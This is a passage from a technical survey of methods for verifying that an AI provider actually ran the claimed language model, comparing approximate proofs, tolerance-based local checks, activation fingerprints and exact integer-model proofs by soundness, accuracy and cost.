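The protocol also needs a separate tolerance for every step, since the error of a false claim can shrink at each one. Das and colleagues set the tolerances from the input backward. The last check compares a claim about the input with the input itself, and accepts only if the error is at most 5Δ₀, where Δ₀ is the error allowed to an honest prover. They then calculate how large the error must be one step earlier to stay above this limit with high probability, and repeat this back to the output, which gives a threshold Δ. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is within Δ₀ of the exact value, and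 it rejects an output that is off by more than Δ, except with a chosen probability.

Every step multiplies the threshold, so the number of extra bits grows with the number of steps. For a circuit with S gates in L layers, the ratio Δ/Δ₀ takes about

L · log S · log(L · log S/error)

bits, up to constant factors, plus a term for the size of the values. The precision is therefore roughly proportional to the depth.

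The constants in their formula are large. For a circuit with 2³⁰ gates, 100 layers and a soundness error of 1/2, it gives about 350,000 bits, or 44 kilobytes, per number. This precision is sufficient, but a sharper analysis might show that much less is necessary. A language model is also far deeper than 100 layers. Adding up 5,120 products takes one layer of multiplications and 13 of additions, so the matrix products of Qwen2.5-32B alone need about 5,000 layers. At that depth, the formula gives more than ten million bits per number, even to process a single token.

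Counting only operations understates the prover's work. Given sufficiently accurate values for all the gates, the prover needs about S · log S operations to produce its messages, and only a few more bits than the messages have. But this count excludes computing the gate values, and every operation is on very long numbers.

### Equivalent descriptions of a circuit can behave differently

The circuit fixes GKR's wiring polynomials, add and mult, only at the gate labels. In a finite field, any low-degree polynomials with the right values at those labels work, because their values elsewhere don't affect correctness. When the proof tolerates small errors, those other values can affect correctness.

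With rounded numbers, those values matter. Das and colleagues give an example with three gates, labelled by 1 and −1. Adding G(u² − 1) to the wiring polynomial doesn't change the circuit, because this term is zero at both labels. But if the two inputs are off by a small amount, one coefficient of the prover's message is off by 4G times that amount. If G is large enough, an honest prover's rounding errors would exceed any fixed tolerance. The protocol therefore has to limit the size of the wiring polynomials' coefficients as well as their degree.

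### What a transformer would still need

The gates in this protocol can only add and multiply, but a transformer also needs exponentials, square roots, divisions and comparisons. The lookup arguments that exact systems use for these steps depend on exact equality, and neither paper has an approximate replacement. A prover could approximate each function by a polynomial over a limited range, as ZIP does, but it would then have to prove that every input lies in that range, which again requires a comparison.

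Another obstacle is that the protocol certifies one number, while Qwen2.5-32B produces about 152,000 scores for each token. Even if a provider proved all of them, the verifier would know each score only to within Δ, so it could be sure which token scored highest only if the gap to the next score was more than 2Δ.

There is also no practical way to bind the proof to a fixed set of weights. Bitan and colleagues say that a polynomial commitment that stays sound for approximate values is still missing. Their example relies on the two trusted hospitals instead. For an open model, the verifier could evaluate the weights' extension itself, but it would have to read all the weights and calculate with long numbers.

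Das and colleagues offer two substitutes for private data, both mainly of theoretical interest:

- **A zero-knowledge version.** The prover commits to each bit of the private input separately, so the proof is longer than that input. For a secret model with 32 billion 16-bit weights, it would exceed 64 gigabytes.
- **A long encoded table of the private input.** The prover fixes the table in advance and the verifier reads random entries. The proof of soundness calls for at least 160 billion such tests.

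A version with one message each way also avoids the Fiat-Shamir problem. The verifier sends all its challenges at once, hidden inside encrypted database queries. The prover prepares a table of answers for all the relevant challenges and responds without learning which entries the verifier looked up. A dishonest prover still succeeds in up to about a quarter of runs. The verifier also cannot prove the result to anyone else, because checking it requires the verifier's secret data.

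Neither group reports an implementation, so nobody knows how long such a proof would take even for a small network.

A provider also couldn't use the numbers from its native run. An honest prover has to be within Δ₀ of the exact result, and a bfloat16 computation is far too inaccurate for that. The provider would have to run the whole model again at high precision, prove that run, and then show that the answer it had already sent is close to the new one. As with the integer models, the second run could choose a different token when two are nearly tied.

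## Fourth position: check the native run locally, within a tolerance

The previous section's approximate proofs need very long numbers because they must control error through the whole computation. The fourth position avoids this by checking one operation at a time. The provider serves customers with its ordinary floating-point system and records the intermediate values. A verifier recomputes an operation from its recorded inputs and accepts the recorded output if rounding could have caused the difference. The recorded inputs already include errors from earlier operations, so the tolerance only has to cover one operation's rounding error and can stay small.

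This approach suits an honest provider well. The tolerance covers every order in which a GPU might add numbers, so nobody has to log the batch size or keep the kernels fixed. The provider also doesn't need an integer version of the model, and customers get the same answers as before.

### The tolerance for one dot product

Each entry of a matrix product is a dot product, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ. Except in cases of overflow or extremely small numbers, a correctly rounded operation returns the exact result times 1 + e, where e is between −u and u. The unit roundoff u is 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format and 2⁻⁸ in bfloat16.

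When a GPU multiplies bfloat16 numbers and adds the products in the 32-bit format, only the n − 1 additions round. The first product goes through all of them and picks up at most n − 1 factors of the form 1 + e. Later products pick up fewer. The computed sum therefore differs from the exact one by at most

γ · (|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

For n = 5,120, γ is about 0.0003. GPUs add in blocks, so each product goes through far fewer than n − 1 additions, and γ can be calculated from the longest chain of additions instead. Song allows for a chain of n/16 + 64 additions, which is 384 here and lowers γ to 0.000023.

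Suppose the absolute values of the products add up to 100, but positive and negative products mostly cancel and leave an exact sum of 3.005. The 32-bit total is then off by at most 0.0023. Rounding it to bfloat16 for storage can add an error of at most 3.005/256, or 0.0117, so the tolerance is about 0.014. The bfloat16 numbers in this range are 1/64 apart, and only two of them, 3 and 3.015625, are close enough to 3.005 to pass.

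The tolerance depends on the absolute values of the products as well as on the result. If the same products had nearly cancelled, leaving a result of 0.001, an honest 32-bit total could be off by more than twice that result. Song shows that no fixed percentage can therefore serve as the tolerance, because some honest results would always fail.

The formula assumes that all rounding errors push in the same direction, although in practice they mostly cancel. Yao and colleagues therefore also use a statistical version, in which γ is roughly 4u√n. For 5,120 terms, this bound is about 18 times tighter, and it holds with a probability of at least 99.93% if rounding errors behave like independent random numbers. If they don't, honest providers may fail the check, but dishonest ones gain no advantage. For an operation with several steps, such as softmax, the bound is calculated step by step, combining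 the error carried through from each step's input with the new error that step adds. They wrote such rules for softmax and 35 other common operations.

### TAO: narrowing a dispute to one operation

TAO, the system that Yao and colleagues built on these bounds, is for open models, which anyone can rerun. The provider publishes a commitment to the input and output and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period, the answer stands. This kind of protocol is called optimistic because it checks the answer only if someone objects.

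A challenger who suspects cheating runs the model and compares the results. If they differ by too much, the two sides look for the place where they first part ways:

1. The provider cuts the model's list of operations into consecutive pieces and commits to the values that enter and leave each one.
2. The challenger recomputes the pieces and names the first one whose output is wrong. This also means accepting that piece's inputs.
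3. They repeat this with the named piece until it contains a single operation.

The models in the tests have between 1,000 and 5,000 operations. With two pieces per round, a dispute over a language model took 13 rounds, and the challenger did between half and all of the computation of one ordinary pass through the model. The settings that TAO needs for normal service made Qwen3-8B only 0.3% slower.

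At the end, both sides agree on the inputs to one operation but disagree about its output. The challenger can demand a check against the derived error bound. If the output is within that bound but still looks wrong, a committee can rerun the operation and vote, using a tighter, measured tolerance. To set this tolerance, Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of GPU with 50 inputs, recorded how far the results of each operation differed, and tripled the largest differences. For language models, the measured thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the derived bounds.

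The choice of tolerance matters against a skilled attacker. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that slightly changes the output of many operations, within the tolerance, to make the model choose a different next token. With the worst-case bounds, it succeeded against Qwen3-8B in up to 12.6% of attempts, depending on how unlikely the target token was. The statistical bounds reduced this to at most 2.4%, and with the measured thresholds it never succeeded. They tested only this way of searching for attacks, and only the 32-bit format. In bfloat16, each rounding of a stored value is 65,536 times coarser, so the tolerance would allow an attacker larger changes.

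TAO also relies on financial penalties. If a provider saves one cent per request by using a smaller model, and checks catch 1% of the cheating, the provider must lose more than a dollar each time it is caught. Someone must also be willing to rerun the model, and most of the committee must be honest.

### FlashProve-Next: proving a random sample

A closed model has no outside challengers because only the provider has the weights. In FlashProve-Next, Song replaces the challenger with a zero-knowledge proof about a random sample of the computation. The serving software records the inputs and outputs of every matrix product and attention step. After the reply, the provider hashes these values into a tree and commits to its root. The Fiat-Shamir transform then picks random blocks, each roughly one matrix product or attention step, and the provider proves that each chosen block's output follows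 from its inputs within the tolerance. The output of one block and the input of the next are the same entry in the tree, so the provider cannot record a different value for each.

The recorded run contains rounding errors, but the proof uses exact arithmetic. It computes the product of the recorded inputs in a finite field, much as the integer systems do, and uses range checks to show that the recorded output is within the tolerance of this product. No random challenge multiplies the error before this check, so the Schwartz-Zippel bound applies as usual. Computing the tolerance also requires the absolute values of the weights, which the provider commits to as a second table.

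Recording only the values between layers would be simpler, but the tolerance would then have to cover errors that pass through several matrix products. Song calculated this tolerance for Qwen3-0.6B, and the median was more than 10⁸⁷ times the layer's own contribution, so the check would accept anything. FlashProve-Next therefore records about seven times as many values.

Song calibrated the test on honest runs of five models with up to 30 billion parameters. The test rejected none of 1,846,272 blocks. If the blocks are independent, the false rejection rate is below about 1.6 per million with 95% confidence. But one proof in the default setting samples 210 points in the computation, so at that rate about one honest response in 3,000 could fail, far more than Song's target of one in a million. To meet the target, Song assumes that every GPU kernel's error stays within its stated bound, in which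 case no honest response can fail.

PyTorch, the software on which most models run, violated this assumption in its default setting by storing partial results of some long sums in bfloat16 instead of the 32-bit format. While Qwen3-0.6B was processing prompts, 2,268 of 3,024 rows in two types of matrix product fell outside the tolerance, some by a factor of 31. A provider can keep its weights and number formats, but it has to turn this setting off, compute the final token scores in the 32-bit format, and adopt Song's rule for picking tokens. The first two changes together reduced throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%.

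### Why 105 samples

Song weights the random choice by cost, using a fixed price list, so a provider cannot hide skipped work by declaring it cheap. Suppose at least half of the total cost lies in bad blocks. Each sample then misses them with probability at most 1/2, and k samples all miss with probability at most

2⁻ᵏ.

Song allows for 2⁶⁴ offline attempts. With k = 105, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. This is half of the total error budget of 2⁻⁴⁰, and the other half covers everything else in the proof.

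A single pool of blocks would not be enough. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 500, writing the reply takes only about 5% of the computation, so a provider could use a model that needs less compute for the whole reply and stay far below the threshold. Song therefore samples separately from the work on the prompt, the work on the reply, and the choices of tokens, taking 105 samples from each for a total of 315.

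Catching a smaller bad fraction s with the same certainty requires k large enough that 2⁶⁴ · (1 − s)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹. The last column of the table shows the probability that, in a single attempt, the samples in one pool would miss bad blocks that make up 0.1% of the pool's compute.

| Threshold | Samples per pool | Samples in total | Chance of missing 0.1% of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 90% |
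| 30% | 205 | 615 | 81% |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 72% |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 50% |

### What the thresholds permit

With the default threshold, the guarantee allows a provider to skip just under half of the work in each pool, or to replace just under half of the tokens, in every response. Song acknowledges this but argues that the common ways of saving money affect much more than half of the blocks.

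A provider just below the threshold would still have to avoid the samples, so the practical limit is lower. If 20% of the compute in one pool is bad, all 105 samples miss it with probability 0.8¹⁰⁵, or about 1 in 15 billion. A provider that retries offline can easily make that many attempts. To limit retries, FlashProve-Next also has a mode in which the customer keeps the commitment and then supplies the random seed. This allows far fewer retries and needs only 51 samples per pool.

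Song's tests on Qwen3-0.6B support the claim about common cheats. When the provider substituted another model or reduced the weights to 4 or 8 bits, blocks that made up at least 68% of the computation failed the check. But the tests also showed that a provider can skip every other layer and record zeros as the inputs to the skipped layers' matrix products. Any matrix times zero is zero, so these products pass. This saved 38% of the computation, but only about 0.01% of the computation counted as bad.

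Song closed the loophole by also checking the steps that lead up to each sampled step, and counting the sampled step as bad if any of them fails. The paper gives two figures, 99% and 38%, for the skipped layers' share of the computation under this rule. The lower figure would still be below the default threshold.

Two other ways to save work remain, and Song excludes both from the guarantee:

- **Ignoring parts of a long text.** Many tokens get so little attention that leaving them out changes the result by less than rounding does. In Qwen3-4B, a provider that knew exactly which ones to drop could save more than half of the computation on a text of 32,768 tokens, and every check would still pass. Recording one more number for each attention step reduces this to about a third.
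- **Zeroing the prompt partway through the model.** From some layer on, the provider replaces everything computed from the prompt with zeros, and the later layers are then consistent with one another. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work on the prompt in an 80-layer model, while only about 4% of the cost counts as bad. It would need software written specifically to fool the checks, and nobody has measured how much it would damage the answers.

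### Small errors can steer the output

Even if every operation passes its check, the final output can be far from the correct one. Zamir (2026) proves this in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* for networks made of matrix products and ReLU activation functions. Suppose a verifier accepts a layer when every entry of its recorded output is within δ of the correct value for the recorded input. For any such network, Zamir constructs a slightly wider one of the same depth that computes the same function. For every input and every target output within the network's normal range, the new network has a set of recorded values that passes all the checks and ends in that target.

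The construction adds a few numbers to each layer that are always zero in an exact run. Each layer doubles them, and the last layer multiplies them by a constant and adds them to the output. In Zamir's example, the network has 20 layers, its scores lie between −20 and 20, and δ is 0.001. The shift in a score is then

honest run: 0 × 2¹⁸ × 0.1526 = 0

dishonest run: 0.001 × 2¹⁸ × 0.1526 = 40.

A shift of 40 can move a score from one end of the range to the other, so the provider can choose which token scores highest. The provider makes a single error, in the first layer, and computes everything afterward correctly. None of the added weights is unusually large. Testing the network on examples cannot reveal them, because they don't change its exact outputs.

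Zamir's verifier uses the same δ for every entry, whereas the tolerance for a dot product depends on its terms. With a tolerance set that way, the extra numbers in the first layer would have a tolerance of practically zero, because their weights are all zero, and the false 0.001 would fail. But the construction still works if an extra number is the difference between two copies of the same value, such as 1 − 1. An honest run still gives exactly 0, but the absolute values now add up to 2. With Song's γ of 0.000023, the verifier has to accept an error of about 0.000046, which grows to 48 after 20 doublings.

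The theorem does not cover attention or normalization, so it does not directly apply to language models. It still rules out any general argument that small local errors must lead to a small final error. The attacks on TAO failed on ordinary models, but Zamir points out that a verifier should not assume the network is ordinary, since whoever built it may want to cheat. This is a particular concern with closed models, because the provider designs the network and nobody outside can look for hidden channels. With an open model from another company, a dishonest provider can only use weak points the model already has.

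One reply is that local checks certify that the provider did the work but do not guarantee the final output. Song, for example, claims that the provider holds a record of a computation that follows the rules, within the thresholds, and that this record leads to the visible response. Two honest runs may produce different texts, and both count as valid. The claim also excludes small tampering by a provider that has done the full computation.

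Local checks within a tolerance work well for a customer who worries about getting a cheaper model, because Zamir's attack requires the provider to run the entire network before adding an error, which saves no money. But they are not enough for a customer who worries about manipulated answers. A provider could use the attack to change a recommendation or a piece of code for one customer and still produce a valid proof with the committed weights. Neither an audit of the model's ordinary behaviour nor a check of the proof would reveal the change. An exact proof of an integer model rules this out because its tolerance is zero. Approximate GKR rules out large errors in the final output, but at a precision that no serving system uses.

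Measured thresholds, like those of TAO's committee, make steering harder but don't remove the problem. Zamir's construction works for any positive δ, and reducing the tolerance a thousandfold requires only ten more doublings.

### Fingerprints for verifiers with the weights

If the verifier has the weights, it can run the model itself and compare a few numbers with the provider's. Checking is much faster than generating the reply, because the verifier can process the whole finished text in a single pass.

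The best-known method of this kind is *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers in the model's final hidden layer, the row of numbers from which it computes the token scores. Large numbers are the least sensitive to rounding. The provider stores them and their positions in 258 bytes, as the coefficients of a polynomial modulo an integer. The polynomial only saves space. Nobody evaluates it at a random point to detect lies, so the method doesn't use the Schwartz-Zippel lemma.

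The verifier decodes the 128 numbers and compares them with its own. In bfloat16, the fingerprint fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. Ong and colleagues tested this on different GPUs, attention kernels and ways of dividing the work:

| Comparison | Exponents that differ, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different hardware or kernels | at most 28 |
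| Short hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

The method made no mistakes in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limit of 38 after looking at the same error statistics. They also report that 8-bit arithmetic differs from bfloat16 by only a small margin, and that slight changes to the prompt or the weights are much harder to detect.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model whose developers used TOPLOC during training to check text generated by computers they did not control. Validators checked the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than those computers generated the text. They could save more time by checking only a random sample, because the computers didn't know which texts would be checked and lost their reward if they failed a check.

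However, this kind of fingerprint does not show which model wrote the text. A provider can write the reply with a small model, run the large model over it once, and submit the correct fingerprint, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge. The soundness error is therefore 1 for the claim that the large model wrote the text.

*DiFR* addresses this with a second method, Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of tokens. Many serving systems choose a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total. If the verifier knows the random seed, it can reproduce the noise, compute the totals itself, and measure how far the provider's token falls below the highest one. Rounding could explain a gap of 0.02, but almost certainly not a gap of 3. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold it set using honest runs.

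More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With 300 tokens, the method separated a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. Smaller changes take more tokens to detect. It took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the provider had stored the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits.

*DiFR* also describes a fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, made by multiplying the hidden numbers by a random matrix that both sides know. This compresses thousands of numbers into as few as two while roughly preserving distances. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. Like TOPLOC, it cannot show that the model wrote the text.

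The results depend on which runs the verifier counts as honest. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, one widely used software library differed from another by about as much as 8-bit storage did. The researchers left that library out of their main honest baseline because including it would have meant tolerating 8-bit storage too. Even without it, mixing GPU types hid the smallest changes. With the simple average, the method could tell a sampling temperature of 1.1 from the correct 1.0 when the verifier's hardware and software matched the provider's, but not when GPU types were mixed.

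These detection rates are not soundness errors, because they cover only particular cheats on particular models, and a soundness error would also have to cover strategies that nobody has tried. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit, although its design uses real commitments. The provider commits to all its intermediate values and reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but its security relies on the observation that dissimilar models produce clearly different intermediate values. Anchuri and colleagues tested several ways to forge such values, and all failed. They describe the design as trading soundness for efficiency.

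Averaging also makes these tests weak against rare cheating. Token-DiFR caps each gap, so one forged token among 5,000 can raise the average by at most 1/5,000 of the cap. That increase can easily be smaller than the variation between honest runs, even if the forged token is the one that matters most to the customer.

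## What exact proofs cost in accuracy and computing time

An exact proof leaves a dishonest provider no tolerance to exploit, but it has drawbacks that local checks of a native run mostly avoid. The integer model is slightly less accurate than the original and slower than 8-bit floating point under heavy traffic, and each proof takes far longer to compute than the answer. The lower accuracy and speed affect every request, but the provider only has to compute proofs for requests that somebody wants proved.

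### Accuracy

Solberg compared the integer versions of three models with their bfloat16 originals. In one test, the model reads Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-2 collection and, at every position, ranks the possible next tokens based on the article so far. Agreement is the share of positions where both versions rank the same token first. Perplexity reflects how much probability the model gave to the tokens that came next. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to guessing among five equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

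The other two tests are MMLU, with 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, with 1,319 school maths problems. For comparison, the table includes FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that providers already use. All figures except agreement are changes from the bfloat16 original.

| Model | Version | Perplexity | Agreement | MMLU (points) | GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
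| Qwen2.5-32B | Integer | +8.3% | 86.3% | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | FP8 | +0.5% | 94.8% | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Integer | +6.6% | 82.4% | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | FP8 | +0.3% | 95.9% | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Integer | +1.9% | 88.7% | −1.6 | −1.4 |

The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has a different top token from the original at 13.7% of positions, yet its test scores hardly fall. The original's top token matches the article's actual next token at 62.0% of positions, and the integer version's matches at 60.4%, a net loss of 1.6 points. The other changes either replaced one wrong token with another or cancelled each other out.

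But small differences compound over a whole reply. If the two versions agreed independently on each token 86.3% of the time, their 100-token replies would match about once in 2.5 million attempts. Even the FP8 version would match the original only about once in 100. A model's predictions are usually more certain for its own text than for an encyclopedia, so the real match rates should be higher, but long replies will still differ.

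Agreement between the integer and floating-point outputs therefore matters most to a provider that answers in floating point and proves the integer version afterwards, since most of its longer replies would have no valid proof. If the provider serves the integer model itself, task scores are more useful to a buyer who mainly wants good answers.

On GSM8K, the original Qwen3-32B solved 54 problems that the integer version missed, and the integer version solved 31 that the original missed. The score fell by only 1.7 points, but the outcome changed on 85 problems. A company that had approved the original for a particular task would therefore have to test the integer version again.

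Perplexity doesn't predict the task scores well either. Qwen2.5-32B has the largest increase in perplexity and the smallest loss on GSM8K. Solberg gives two reasons why the Qwen3 models lose more on tasks:

- **They are less certain of their exam answers.** On a sample of MMLU questions, Qwen2.5's favourite answer was typically about 4,000 times as likely as the runner-up. For the Qwen3 models, the ratio was around 300. The integer arithmetic shifted such ratios by a factor of six to ten in all three models, which changes more answers when the original ratio is small.
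- **Qwen3-32B changed its style on the maths problems.** The integer version began 527 answers by thinking aloud, compared with 92 for the original, and both versions make more mistakes in that style. With the original's mix of styles and the same accuracy within each style, the integer version would have scored about 93.9%, the same as the original.

There is less evidence about FlashProve's accuracy. According to Solberg, its top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of WikiText-2 texts and 9.4% on another. Both rates are lower than Sable's 13.7% on Qwen2.5-32B, although the models and texts differ. FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmark, so these figures do not show how much worse its answers are.

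Completeness seems to be a smaller problem. Solberg looked for inputs that would stop an honest prover by pushing Sable's integer function out of range, and found none in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble. The search covered prompts but not generated text, and someone who knows the weights might still find such an input.

### Time, price and proof size

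Even without proofs, the integer model is slower to serve when many requests run at once. On one RTX PRO 6000, a recent Nvidia GPU with 96 GB of memory, Solberg's engine generates 27.5 tokens per second for a single request to Qwen2.5-32B, while the serving system SGLang generates 25.3 with FP8. With 32 requests at once, and including the time to read the prompts, the integer engine generates 213 tokens per second and SGLang 366. A busy provider that already uses FP8 would therefore need about 1.7 times as many GPUs.

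Sable's proof of a 4,096-token text takes 92.5 seconds on the same GPU, 50 times as long as the integer engine takes for the same work. The ratio falls to 41 for a 16,384-token text. A provider would more likely compare the proof with the software it uses now, and the ratio is about 90 against FP8 in SGLang.

These ratios also depend on how much of the text the model generated. In Solberg's test, it generated only 16 of the 4,096 tokens. Proving takes about the same time for each prompt or generated token, but the model takes much longer to generate a token than to process one from the prompt. For a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply, the engine takes about 20 seconds when it handles one request at a time, and a proof would take roughly five times as long. When the engine handles 32 such requests together, each uses about 2.4 seconds of GPU time, and the ratio rises above 40 again.

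Pogorelec reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 with 24 CPU cores. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model in FP8 with vLLM on eight H100s, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Razzaq reports that batching raises the speed from 17.4 tokens per second for a single request to 111 for a batch of 24. A 1,024-token request, the longest FlashProve accepts, takes about a minute to prove alone. In a batch of 24, it uses nine seconds of GPU time, but the customer waits nearly four minutes for the whole batch to finish.

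Most of those 110 tokens per second are text the model reads. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default certifies only one generated token, the integer model's top choice after the given text. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, as well as the random sampling and the stopping rule.

The table compares the two systems. The fifth column shows the proving time, in trillionths of a second, divided by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters each token uses.

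| System and model | GPU | Tokens | Proving time | Per parameter and token | Proof size | Verification, one CPU core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4 × 4,096 | 253.1 s | 0.48 | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 0.75 | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
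| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 6.27 | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 | 18.8 MB per request | 21 s |

The two systems take about the same time for the same amount of model computation, even though FlashProve also hides the weights. However, FlashProve works on shorter texts, where attention is a small part of the computation. Both are much faster than zkLLM, which took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model (30.2 in the table's units), partly because zkLLM ran on an older A100 GPU.

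Sable is much less efficient on Qwen3-30B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token, but the work of computing attention and committing to the weights does not shrink in proportion. The proof takes 41 times as long as reading the prompt alone. It takes 17 times as long as the full inference, but Solberg's engine generates text unusually slowly for this model, which lowers that ratio.

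Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents at a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, or 4.4 cents when four texts share a proof. A 16,384-token proof costs 28 cents. Computing the 4,096-token answer without a proof costs about 0.13 cents at the same rental price. A customer might pay six cents to check a legal document or a disputed answer, but that expense would be hard to justify for every chat message.

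The proof is also much larger than the reply, which is usually a few kilobytes of text. Sable's smallest proof of Qwen2.5-32B is 134.8 MiB. Solberg plans to send the customer only a second, smaller proof that the verifier accepted the first. The hashing part of that second proof would add about 6% to the proving time for 4,096 tokens, but several other parts do not exist yet.

noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports much smaller proofs for a system called Attestable, at 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, which take less than a second to verify. Its reported speed is 53 to 77 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, compared with Sable's 41 to 65 on a model of similar size. However, Attestable's developers call these alpha results and do not name the proof system. Without its parameters, nobody can tell whether the small proofs have a soundness error comparable to Sable's.

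Lagrange Labs advertises that its system, DeepProve, produces proofs up to 60 times faster than the previous best system and verifies them 671 times faster, but these ratios cannot be compared with timings on other models. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, built a system on DeepProve's code and measured it on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. In that range, almost all the proving time comes from the weights, and several requests can share that work. Proving twelve requests together took 181.9 seconds, 6.5 times faster than proving them separately.

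### The price of more precision

Proving the original floating-point arithmetic would avoid the loss of accuracy but take far longer. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) estimate in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* that simulating floating point could make proving more than 1,200 times slower, while their timings for integer versions come from actual proofs with DeepProve. The factor would differ for another proof system, but applied to Sable's 92.5 seconds it would mean about 31 hours. Avoiding a loss of one or two benchmark points hardly justifies that much extra time.

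Adding a few bits in the right place is more worthwhile. To find out which integer steps hurt accuracy, Solberg increased the precision of one step at a time. In Qwen2.5-32B, computing the softmax in double precision did not improve accuracy. Storing the queries and keys, the numbers that attention compares to decide which earlier tokens matter, in 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the gap in perplexity. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same change removed the whole gap.

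These more precise versions are not yet provable, because the larger numbers break the bounds that prevent overflow. Solberg estimates that a provable version with 12-bit queries and keys would take 1.3 times as long to prove for 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long for 16,384. The estimate comes from a model of the prover's work that has been off by more than a factor of two for short texts.

Yoon and colleagues tested nine language models and similarly found that rounding the activations reduced accuracy more than rounding the weights. In several large models, most of the loss came from the lookup table for one over the square root, which normalization uses. Making only that table finer brought accuracy close to the original. Using fewer bits elsewhere did not reduce proving time proportionally, so using as few bits as possible everywhere is a poor strategy.

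Lim and Yong's first integer version of TinyLlama stored the running total that each layer adds to in 12 bits, and it produced nonsense. With about 24 bits, the text was normal again, and the integer version agreed with floating point at 84.8% to 84.9% of WikiText-2 positions. Either version's output could have come with a valid proof, because a proof only shows that the provider ran the integer model it committed to.

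### Proving only some of the layers

Lim and Yong reduce the proving time by leaving most of the computation unproved. Their method cuts the run into chunks, roughly two per layer:

1. The provider commits to the values that pass between all the chunks.
2. A random challenge then selects a few chunks.
3. The provider proves these chunks exactly, along with the first and last ones, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer.

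On TinyLlama, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22.0% of the time needed to prove all 47 and produced a proof 6.8% as large. Proving only some chunks also made it feasible to handle a much larger model, Llama-2-70B. On a CPU server with 2 TB of memory, Lim and Yong proved 5 of its 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds, producing a 4.34 MiB proof that took 46.3 seconds to verify.

Checking only a sample of chunks makes the guarantee much weaker. In the Llama run, the challenge selected 3 of 161 chunks at random, and the other two chunks checked were the fixed ones at the ends. The random sample has a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of including a single false chunk. With 20 random chunks, the chance would still be only 12.4%.

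An exact proof checks only the selected chunk it covers. Sampling chunks can therefore miss errors in the unselected ones, just as comparing two long lists at a few random positions can miss differences elsewhere.

Sampling works much better against a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model. If half of the 161 chunks are false, three samples miss all of them only about 12.5% of the time, and if every chunk is false, one sample is enough. Changing a single chunk could still alter the answer, but it saves no work, because the provider has to compute all the later chunks from the changed values to keep them consistent. Other protocols that commit to a whole run and open only random parts of it have the same weakness against small changes.

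Even the equations inside a selected chunk are not completely exact. Lim and Yong note that the normalization code accepts a small range of results, and nobody has shown that every result in the range leads to the same tokens.

The random challenge also has to come from outside the provider. Otherwise, the provider can retry offline until the sample contains no false chunks. On GPT-2, one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, and a provider with half of its chunks false would need about eight attempts to pass a check of three samples.

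A provider could instead prove complete answers, but only for a random sample of requests. It would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones to prove. If a proof takes 90 times as much GPU time as the answer, proving 1% of requests would nearly double total GPU time. Only the proved answers would have the full guarantee of an exact proof. For the rest, customers would rely on the risk of being caught to deter the provider from cheating. Every customer would still get the less accurate integer model, because any answer might be selected for proof.

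### The missing comparison

The published tests do not show whether buyers would notice the difference between an integer model and its original. WikiText-2 involves no task, and MMLU answers are single letters. GSM8K answers were limited to 256 tokens for Qwen2.5 and 1,024 for the Qwen3 models. Solberg also tested the Qwen3 models without the chat format that customers would use. Many customers now run models as agents on tasks that take tens of thousands of tokens, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

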